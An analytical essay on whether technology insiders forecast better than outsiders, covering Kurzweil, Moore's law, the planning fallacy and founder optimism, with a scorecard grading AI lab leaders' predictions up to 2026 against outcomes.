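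Assessors disagreed about the second statement almost as much as the scale allows. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, can be no higher than 2, which happens only if half the assessors say "true" and the other half "false". It was 1.7 for this statement and 1.6 for the claim about disks. The disagreement about disks is easy to explain. Kurzweil was right about the direction of change, since most new laptops had no spinning disk by 2019, but wrong to write "fully", since data centres still depended on such disks.

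One of his best forecasts for 2019 and all of the unanimous failures therefore came from his own field. In the biological example, he was off by more than 20 years of life, and no biological forecast in his other books stands out as being as clearly successful as his computer chess forecast. This is at most weak evidence that knowing about computers helped him.

The test is also not entirely fair, because average life expectancy depends on whole populations and health systems, while a chess match needs only one machine. Kurzweil might have done just as badly forecasting the effect of computers on national income. The assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, like those in 2013, were also told to disregard how trivial a statement was, which could favour whichever field had more easy ones. In a better test, someone who had not seen the ratings would label every statement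 by field, kind and difficulty, and only similar statements would be compared.

### More accurate, but better calibrated?

The evidence suggests that insiders may have been slightly more accurate than outsiders. This advantage appears in the 1950 study and in J. Scott Armstrong's reading of Wise, and it seems to be in knowing what will eventually work. Long-running trends have usually been a better guide to dates than expert opinion, and outsiders can look up those trends too. Luu may be right that people with really deep knowledge do much better than this, but a handful of remembered cases isn't enough to establish it.

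There is no comparable evidence that insiders are better calibrated, because their popular books give almost no probabilities. The clearest case from a popular book is that of two outsiders, Kahn and Wiener, who seem to have expected at least 90% of their hundred innovations to arrive on time. About 45% did. Muehlhauser considered that substantially worse than the overconfidence typical of untrained people answering general-knowledge questions. For insiders there are only hints. For example, the forecast about voice that Negroponte called "certain" did no better than the one he called a guess.

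The best large set of expert probabilities comes from politics and economics. Over 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 estimates from 284 experts who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. Their specialties, experience and access to secret information made no difference to their accuracy. Journal of Accountancy's *Signs of the Times* even describes the more specialized forecasters as less accurate.

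Social scientists were no more accurate than members of the public in two more recent tournaments, according to UCLA Anderson Review, even though they could update their forecasts every month for a year.

Insiders may have a greater advantage in technology than in politics, because an engineer can test a prototype and a chief executive can decide to build the product. A political scientist can't test or control a revolution. This advantage should help insiders predict their own next product, but it should help much less in predicting what customers, doctors or regulators will do ten years later.

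A small lead in accuracy would not make up for overconfidence. Suppose an insider's forecasts come true 50% of the time and an outsider's 45%. If the insider gives each forecast a 90% chance and the outsider gives each one 50%, the insider's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.41 and the outsider's is 0.25. A reader who trusted the stated probabilities would do better with the outsider.

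## Why did insiders' predictions go wrong?

Most of the insiders expected events too early, but some predictions were too late. Gates doubted that he would live to see programs with elements of human intelligence, and Collins's date for the $1,000 genome was 11 years too late. The errors had several causes, some of which made predictions too early and others too late.

### Small errors in a growth rate

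Extending an exponential trend requires knowing its growth rate, and even Moore's law has been stated with three different rates. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every 12 months for ten years. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*. Intel executive David House put it at 18 months, a figure Moore never formally accepted, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law*. People often use the 18-month figure for computing speed and the two-year figure for transistors, but the two are easy to confuse.

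Suppose an author assumes that something doubles every 18 months when it actually doubles every 24. After t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/2), but the author predicts 2^(t/1.5). The prediction is too high by a factor of 2^(t/6), which doubles every six years.

| Years ahead | Real growth | Forecast growth | Forecast too high by | When the forecast level arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 times | 10 times | 1.8 times | Year 6.7 |
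| 10 | 32 times | 102 times | 3.2 times | Year 13.3 |
| 20 | 1,024 times | 10,321 times | 10.1 times | Year 26.7 |

The error in the date is much smaller than the error in the quantity. The wait is always a third longer than the author expected, so an author who overestimates computing power by a factor of ten is wrong about the date by less than seven years. Confusing the rates the other way round makes a forecast too late, so a level that the author expects after 20 years arrives after 15.

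The gap widens over longer periods. The largest chips went from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 8 billion in 2015, very close to a doubling every two years. A doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.6 trillion, or about 200 times as many.

Even with good data, a forecaster can only estimate the rate of progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts for the costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels and many industrial chemicals. Starting from a past date, they took the average yearly change over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this about 6,400 times. The squared error, on a logarithmic scale, grew roughly in proportion to t + t²/5, where t is the number of years ahead. The first term comes from random yearly changes, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the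 estimated rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. By this formula, the typical error is about 1.8 times as large at twenty years as at ten.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in trend forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trends implied. They had excluded 13 other technologies, such as nuclear power, because their costs showed no clear improvement over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to exclude, so the real record of trend forecasts may be somewhat worse.

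Authors introduce a stronger bias when they choose data to suit a theory. Kurzweil's evidence that computing was growing faster than exponentially included one very old point from before silicon chips. According to Luu, that point pulled the early part of the curve down and made the fitted line bend upwards in the future. Authors can also apply a good trend to the wrong property. The amount of data that fit on a square inch of hard disk grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, but disks sped up far less because they had moving parts.

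### From a working device to daily use

Even after engineers can build a device, its spread depends on price, habit, law and rival products. Suppose an author gives each of these an 80% chance of being favourable by the forecast date. If they are independent, the chance that all four are favourable is about 41% (0.8⁴). The author can be right that each obstacle will probably disappear and still be wrong to expect the device to be in common use, as Gates was when he expected pocket computers to replace tickets and keys.

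*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes a common way of thinking in which technology drives change and society is a source of "barriers" that policy can remove. Forecasts based on this view nearly always predict adoption too early, because people can be slow to take up a device but cannot use it before it exists.

A predicted device may also turn out to be less useful than it looked. One reader commenting on *Futurism's Track Record* gave the example of airships, which authors had expected to capture cities and sink navies. Manufacturers were producing many airships by the First World War, but weak frames and wind resistance made them useless for those purposes.

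### Planning from the inside

People often believe their own project will finish on schedule even though they know most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy in 1979. They argued that planners tend to think through the steps of their own project when they should also ask how long similar projects took.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who had nearly finished their theses when they would submit them. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their best estimate. They also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished even by then. Professionals make the same mistake. Buehler and colleagues cite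 a study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauls of power station equipment would take.

In a later experiment, about 94% of students predicting when they would finish a computer assignment reported thinking about their plans for it, and only 9% about their past experience. Reminding them that they usually finished about a day before a deadline made little difference. The bias disappeared only when they also had to describe how this assignment could take that long too. Students who finished later than predicted tended to blame temporary causes specific to the task, so they had little reason to predict differently next time.

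Outside observers were no more accurate, but they made the opposite mistake. When other students predicted how long the same people would take, their guesses were 1.7 days too long on average, while the people doing the work had guessed 1.3 days too short.

These experiments apply most directly to an author's own projects, such as *The Road Ahead*, which came out a year late. Most books instead forecast the work of whole industries, but Moravec's timetable for robots is still laid out like a plan. It goes through the computers each generation would need rather than starting from how long earlier robots had taken to get out of the laboratory.

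Founders are also very confident in their own firms. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. 81% gave their own firm at least a 7 in 10 chance of succeeding, and 33% gave it 10 in 10. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner. However, some of the others are sold rather than closed, and high-technology firms seem to do better.

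A comparison within the survey avoids these problems. On average, the owners gave their own firms 8.1 chances in 10 of success, but similar firms only 5.9. The average firm can't have better prospects than the average firm of its kind. Cooper and colleagues suggested that people exaggerate the attractions of an option once they have chosen it. Confident people may also be more likely to start firms. Using surveys from 18 countries, *I think I can, I think I can* found that people's belief in their own skills was the factor most strongly associated with starting a business. Confidence tended to be higher in countries where new firms were less likely to survive.

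Working in an industry seems to reduce this optimism. In *Industry and startup experience on entrepreneur forecast performance in new firms*, Cassar (2014) studied 2,304 founders and found that those with experience in their industry made more accurate and less biased forecasts, with the greatest benefit in high technology. Having started a company before made no significant difference.

### What managers know better than analysts

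Company earnings are a good test of inside knowledge because managers and outside analysts forecast the same number. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared the two groups' forecasts of annual earnings per share. Managers were more accurate when the result depended on their own decisions, for example when a firm had unusually large inventories, spare capacity or a loss. Analysts were more accurate when a firm's results moved with the wider economy, including energy costs. Neither group was more accurate for firms whose results moved with the rest of their industry.

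Managers seem to use what analysts know. *Analyst Forecasts, Managerial Learning, and Corporate Investment* found that investment followed analysts' forecasts more closely at firms more exposed to the wider economy.

Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) found that the relative accuracy of managers' forecasts rose by about 6.5% during the recession of 2007 to 2009, based on more than 60,000 forecasts issued from 2002 to 2017. This seems at first to be counterevidence, but knowing how a recession will affect one's own firm is different from knowing that a recession is coming. The period also included only one recession.

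Forecasting next year's earnings is much easier than forecasting 2020 in a book from 1999, but in both cases insiders know more about their own organization than about the world outside it. Collins correctly predicted when his own project would finish, but not how doctors would prescribe. Much of what readers want to learn from a trade book lies outside the author's firm, where Hutton and colleagues found that managers had no advantage.

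### Promises and money

Insiders have practical reasons to make bold predictions. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how people use promises about technology, whether or not the promises come true. Brown and Michael explain that such promises help a field raise money and coordinate its work, especially before it has any products. They examined xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. The promise was a convenient supply of organs, but people disputed whether patients' bodies would reject them and whether animal diseases would spread to people.

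Expectations Network's *About the network* describes early hype as often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". Brown and Michael write that people in a field also have a reason to restrain hype, because broken promises can damage their reputations and drive away investors.

It is hard to tell how much of any error comes from such incentives. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They list vested interests as one source of bias in expert opinion, along with experts copying one another and relying on the same information. The genome project's supporters, whose motives Lewontin questioned, may well have believed their own promises. The owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey had little to gain by exaggerating to researchers, which suggests that much of founders' optimism is sincere.

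A commercial interest can make predicted dates too late as well as too early. Brooks, for example, sells wheeled robots, so he has a reason to expect delays in the technology they compete with.

### Bold authors and missing feedback

Experts who write popular books might not be typical experts. Suppose five engineers expect useful home robots in 2010, 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2060. A publisher looking for an exciting book will probably choose the engineer who says 2010. The published date is then likely to be too early, even if all five engineers are honest and unbiased.

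This is a guess about publishers, but there is evidence that people admire the wrong forecasters. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in The Wall Street Journal, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events had the worst record overall. His forecasts were off by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others, according to Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020). Denrell and Fang's paper, *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, reports consistent results from two laboratory experiments.

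Fang, quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang's research on the prediction of extreme events is mentioned*, argues that bold forecasters overestimate how likely extreme events are. If 10 of 100 possible surprises happen, someone who predicts all 100 gets 10 right and 90 wrong. A more careful forecaster might predict four and get three right. Readers who remember only the successes will prefer the first forecaster, and anyone who knows Kurzweil only for his chess prediction is in a similar position.

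Popular books also tend to need one big idea. Scientific American reports that in Tetlock's study of experts, the worst forecasters were those who "know one big thing" and apply it aggressively. Luu noticed the same habit in futurists such as Kurzweil, who applied exponential growth to almost everything.

Authors could correct these habits if they got regular feedback, but long-range forecasts provide very little. When Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, the first deadline in his 1999 book was still four years away. Looking back doesn't always help either, because people commonly redefine old expectations to fit what happened, as Brown and Michael note. Kurzweil did this when he accepted products on sale as evidence of common use. Luu found that poor predictors often pick out a few successes to promote their next predictions. A lack of feedback doesn't itself make dates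 early or late, but it allows an author to repeat the same error in book after book. Brooks is a rare exception because he reviews his own list of predictions every year.

### When insiders are too pessimistic

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser's impression was that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become possible. Insiders can make this mistake because they know the limits of their own methods. Gates knew how little software could understand in 1995, but those limits were a poor guide to what language models could later do, because language models work differently. Similarly, Collins got the date of the $1,000 genome wrong because new sequencing machines came along.

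Insiders who make predictions by picturing the steps towards a goal can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. They tend to overlook delays when they can picture every step, but when they can't picture one, they may conclude that the goal is out of reach, even though somebody else may be trying a different approach.

Knowing a method's limits still helps predict how that method will develop. Around 2000, chip engineers were right that processors could not keep getting faster in the usual way. That limit did not stop computers from improving, because designers found other ways to use the extra transistors, including in the graphics cards that later ran neural networks.

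### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Moore's law is the best argument for making bold forecasts. Moore wanted customers to design their computers around the newest chips. Chip companies then treated the rate he predicted as the pace they had to match to keep up with competitors, and the Computer History Museum calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. Luu recalls that companies later raced to beat the official industry roadmap, so for a while chips improved faster than the roadmap's forecast.

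The chip forecast worked because the companies that read it could carry it out and check their progress with each new chip. Collins had similar control over the genome project, but Gates could not control how quickly customers adopted new technology, and Moravec could not control how quickly robot hands improved. Brown and Michael warn that many confident visions of the future have failed because materials did not behave as expected or the public was not interested.

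Optimism might also help by making people work harder. Cooper and colleagues thought it probably contributed to the long hours of the business owners they surveyed, half of whom worked at least 60 hours a week. Buehler and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because students who connected the assignment with their past experience predicted later dates than the others but did not finish significantly later. Deadlines had a much clearer effect. Students given one week took 4.3 days on average, and students given two weeks took 9.1. An enforced deadline may therefore speed up a project more than an optimistic prediction.

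### Early, late or just uncertain

The causes differ in their usual effect on forecast dates.

| Cause | Usual effect on dates | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Noise | Too early if the assumed growth is too fast, too late if it is too slow |
| Treating a working device as one in daily use | Too early | A shock such as the pandemic can speed up adoption |
| Planning from the inside | Too early | People usually meet firm deadlines |
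| Relying on knowledge of one's own firm | Noise in forecasts about the wider world | It helps with the firm's own results |
| Raising money and selling | Too early | Too late for a rival's technology |
| Selection of bold authors | Too early | Bold denials also attract readers, as Stoll's did |
| Little feedback | No direction of its own | It preserves whatever bias the author already has |
| Dismissing other methods | Too late | Correct if no other method works |

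More of these causes make predicted dates too early than too late, which fits the record of Kurzweil, Collins and Moravec. But removing a bias leaves the random errors. In Buehler and colleagues' experiment, the students who lost their optimistic bias predicted dates that were too late about as often as too early, yet they missed by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days for students who had received no help.

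## How accurate have AI lab leaders been so far?

The heads of today's AI companies have most of the reasons for optimism that earlier insiders had. They sell the technology, raise money on its promise and plan its development step by step. But they often forecast only months or a few years ahead, so readers can check their predictions sooner than they could check Kurzweil's or Moravec's.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, later founded its rival xAI, and also runs the car maker Tesla. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did not lead a lab but was working part-time at Google when he made his forecast about radiologists.

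Most of these people's forecasts come from interviews and blog posts. Suleyman also made some in a trade book, *The Coming Wave* (2023).

### Fourteen forecasts that have come due

Quotation marks in the table show the forecaster's own words.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Kind | Due by | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2011 | An impressive "proto-AGI" learns basic vision, hearing, movement and language | Capability | 2019 | DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, but could not hear | Weakly false |
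| Musk, 2014 | Tesla drivers go "from highway on ramp to highway exit without touching any controls" | Capability | 2015 | Tesla offered this route in 2018, but drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel | False |
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | Capability | 2021 | Programs matched radiologists on some narrow tasks | Weakly false |
| Hinton, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now" | Jobs | 2021 | The number of US radiologists kept growing | False |
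| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis are on the road | Adoption | 2020 | Tesla started with a handful in June 2025, each with a safety monitor | False |
| Amodei, August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, a model could seem like a well-educated person | Capability | August 2026 | Models could hold such conversations on almost any subject | Weakly true, hedged |
| Suleyman, September 2023 | With a little human help, an AI turns $100,000 into $1 million by selling online | Capability | 2024 | Nobody showed one doing it | False |
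| Musk, April 2024 | AI is "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Capability | 2025 | Models beat most people at some tasks and failed at others | False |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "join the workforce" | Adoption | 2025 | Programmers handed whole tasks to agents, but few other workers did | Weakly true, hedged |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents materially change the output of companies | Economy | 2025 | Few firms outside software saw a large change | Weakly false, hedged |
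| Hassabis, January 2025 | Drugs designed with AI by his company Isomorphic Labs enter clinical trials | Capability | 2025 | None did, and Hassabis moved the target to the end of 2026 | False |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Adoption | September 2025 | AI wrote about half at Anthropic and less elsewhere | False |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing essentially all of the code" | Adoption | March 2026 | AI wrote over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Weakly false, hedged |
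| OpenAI, 2025 | AI is "capable of making very small discoveries" | Capability | 2026 | AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics | True |

Only one of the ten firm forecasts, OpenAI's, came true. Two of the four that were hedged with "may" or "could" were mostly true. Most of these forecasts are famous, some because they failed, so one in ten is not an estimate of how often lab leaders are right.

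Other lists have the same problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the "loudest" public predictions. It had settled five of them by September 2026. The four that failed came from Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman, and the one that succeeded was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run a lab, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata found that most predictions about 2025 on a yearly list had overestimated AI, but warned that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results.

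For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions each year for the next 12 months. It has graded 69 of them: 33 hits (48%), 13 partly right and 23 misses. Grading its own predictions probably helps its score, but it never drops one from the list. Most of the misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but that happened later.

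### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known forecast while answering a question about jobs at a Council on Foreign Relations event (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in 12 months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure.

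He did not specify whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was far off. Fortune (2026) reported that AI was generating about 30% of the code at Microsoft in April 2025, and that Salesforce gave a similar figure. It also cited a study in the journal *Science* in which researchers found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions they examined from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

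The forecast could be read more generously as covering only Anthropic's own code. About seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that it was probably false even on this reading. Redwood, which studies AI safety, estimated that AI had written around half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to the company's shared codebase. The share would be closer to 90% if it included scripts that somebody runs once and throws away, but people don't usually count those.

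Amodei defended his forecast. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code there, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". In early 2026, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places". Kurzweil defended his predictions for 2009 in much the same way.

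Amodei's forecast was still much closer than most of Musk's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of merged code was above 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's headline gave a figure above 90%, but the article gave 80%. If the share was still below 90% in May, Amodei's date was at least eight months too early, but he had foreseen a large change in how his engineers worked.

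Redwood Research estimates, based on his range of three to six months, that he put the odds of reaching 90% within six months at about 65%. A miss at that confidence gives a squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for someone who gave even odds.

The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. Patel objected that compilers, which translate programs into instructions a computer can run, already write all the lines in one sense. Amodei agreed that his forecast had set "a very weak criterion". He described harder milestones, such as AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish and, later still, a 90% drop in demand for engineers.

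In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the latest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

### Agents and radiologists

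In January 2025 Altman wrote that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself. The table has separate scores for Altman's two claims.

Newport argues in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Altman meant a worker that people could assign projects to, as they would a human employee. Programmers did start using agents like this in 2025, and by September Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. General-purpose agents that book trips or fill in spreadsheets attracted far fewer users. AI Forecast Ledger marks the whole forecast as missed, but that seems too harsh, because Altman predicted only the "first" agents and said "may".

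Hinton's forecast about radiologists also combines a claim about capability with one about jobs. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said at the time that it might take ten. He concluded that people should stop training for the profession.

AI Forecast Ledger scores Hinton on the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. US researchers projected a further rise of about 26% by 2055. Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, since hospitals had a shortage of them and a student who followed it would have missed a good career. But the number of radiologists doesn't show whether software can read scans better than people can. By 2021 some programs matched specialists at particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer on a mammogram,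 though none could do everything a radiologist does.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing. Even if he had been right about images, his advice would not have followed, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

### Musk's dates

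Musk has made enough predictions with deadlines for others to calculate a hit rate. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. found that seven of 43 predictions came true on time (16%). They searched his posts, news reports and interviews, and used an AI research tool to look for more. They included only predictions whose stated or implied deadline had passed, and left out trivial ones and those he could easily fulfil himself, such as promising an announcement.

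They acknowledged that journalists may report his failures more eagerly than his successes. But thousands of people read an earlier version of their list and were invited to point out omissions, and the corrections made little difference.

Musk is unusual in having said how confident he is. In 2024 he wrote that he generally aims for the date by which he has a 50% chance of success, so half his predictions should be late and half early. If that were true and the predictions were independent, he would get seven or fewer of 43 right only about once in 200,000 tries. The predictions are not independent, since one delay at Tesla can make several wrong, but this alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

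Working inside the companies does not seem to have helped Musk. He was right in 2 of 17 predictions about Tesla and cars and 2 of 10 about SpaceX. Including three smaller companies, he was right in 5 of 33 predictions about his own firms (15%) and 2 of 10 about everything else (20%). Hutton and colleagues found that managers have an advantage in forecasting results that depend on their own decisions, but they studied earnings for a single year, while Musk was setting dates for machines nobody had built. The count also excludes easy promises, including some predictions he would have gotten right.

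Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than "any one human" by the end of 2025 is harder to score than his forecasts about cars because he didn't define "smarter". jessicata called it "mostly false", since by then models were superhuman at some things and weak at others. But "any one human" includes the best people in every field, and no model was then better than the best mathematicians or novelists at their own work. In August 2026 Musk predicted superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027, which appears to push the date back two years (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*).

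### DeepMind's founders

Legg is best known for predicting a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a date that has not yet arrived. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he predicted an early version of AGI (a "proto-AGI") within eight years. It would see, hear, move and use language at a basic level, and learn to solve simple, unfamiliar problems. In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single neural network that could describe pictures, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It could not hear and was mediocre at much of this, but it resembled what Legg had described. His eight-year forecast was about two and a half years late, a better record than Kurzweil's or Moravec's on robots.

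The forecast was also bold, because few AI researchers in 2011 would have expected one network to do so many things. Neural networks had not yet won the image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous.

Hassabis's failed forecast was about his own project, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind. In January 2025 he expected it to have medicines in clinical trials by the end of the year. A year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. Such delays are common in drug development, and this one looks more like the planning fallacy than a mistake about AI.

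In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposed a new version of the Turing test in which an AI system would try to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website. It would have to research products, deal with manufacturers and write the sales listings. He thought this would be possible with minor human help within about a year, and probably with none in three to five years. The first of those dates passed in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and Claude lost money, partly by selling goods below cost and handing out discounts. Suleyman's forecast for a fully autonomous version runs until 2028, so it is still open.

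### Leaders compared with other forecasters

A poor score on famous forecasts matters less if everyone else did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argued in October that this is roughly what happened. He compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

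Todd began with his own forecasts, then added other people's. His sources were an article he published in March 2025, a survey of AI researchers, the scenario *AI 2027*, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he joined in August 2025. This is a reasonable way to learn from one's mistakes, but it is not a random sample of forecasts.

He also has a stake in the answer. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, and he writes a newsletter about AGI. Critics said his March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, repeated company hype. A finding that progress was faster than he expected helps him rebut them. He does publish his errors, including two formal forecasts that were much too slow, with outcomes outside the range he had given.

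Much of the comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists every month, alongside superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel runs for three years and is meant to replace anecdotes with numbers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute corrected an early report after readers noticed that it had mistakenly presented the answers to one question as direct estimates of AI's progress. The question had asked people to predict how panellists would later judge that progress.

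The table below uses several tests of AI. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. LiveCodeBench Pro contains problems from programming contests, SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Except for work tasks, the rows about the end of 2025 come from a survey that Epoch AI scored in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

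| Measure | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% | Almost none |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, and most others lower) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 81% | Too optimistic |
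| Task length, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 | Too slow |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |

Most of these errors are in the direction Todd described, but "almost everyone" seems a little strong given the survey about 2025. Its median forecast was right on FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. Respondents also expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% a year earlier than Todd expected them to reach 32%.

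Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and by early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. On a steady trend, a score takes about as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, because each is a doubling. He had expected a score of 10% to rise to only about 12% in that time.

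His rule for company leaders also needs some care, because short comparisons miss the longest delays. In an 18-month comparison, a six-month forecast that comes true after 18 months counts as three times too early, but a two-year forecast that will take six years doesn't count yet. Amodei's forecast about code fits the rule well, but Musk's promises about cars would have broken it easily.

Specialists have not always predicted better than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Such rules suit rare events and slow-moving numbers, which many of the questions were about. AI has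 advanced quickly since 2024, and specialists predicted that progress more accurately than superforecasters in Todd's comparison.

### Almost nobody expected the mathematics

AI researchers made the largest error in Todd's comparison. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median estimate was about 2054.

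AI solved such problems in 2026, some 28 years before that date. By October it had solved hundreds of important open problems. According to Todd, it also seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations for flowing fluids, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, so his squared gap is 0.86. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new ideas, but it turned out to be narrow.

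AI researchers have sometimes been more accurate. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach a series of milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their dates with later results and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only the milestone of beating people at the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected AI to reach, fell outside their 90% confidence range. This good calibration makes the 2054 median harder to dismiss as the usual ignorance about the distant future.

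Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". OpenAI was more cautious. According to jessicata, it expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones only in 2028 and beyond. The company was right about 2026, but the more significant discoveries came about two years earlier than it expected. Lab leaders and their companies therefore sometimes underestimate how fast their own technology will advance.

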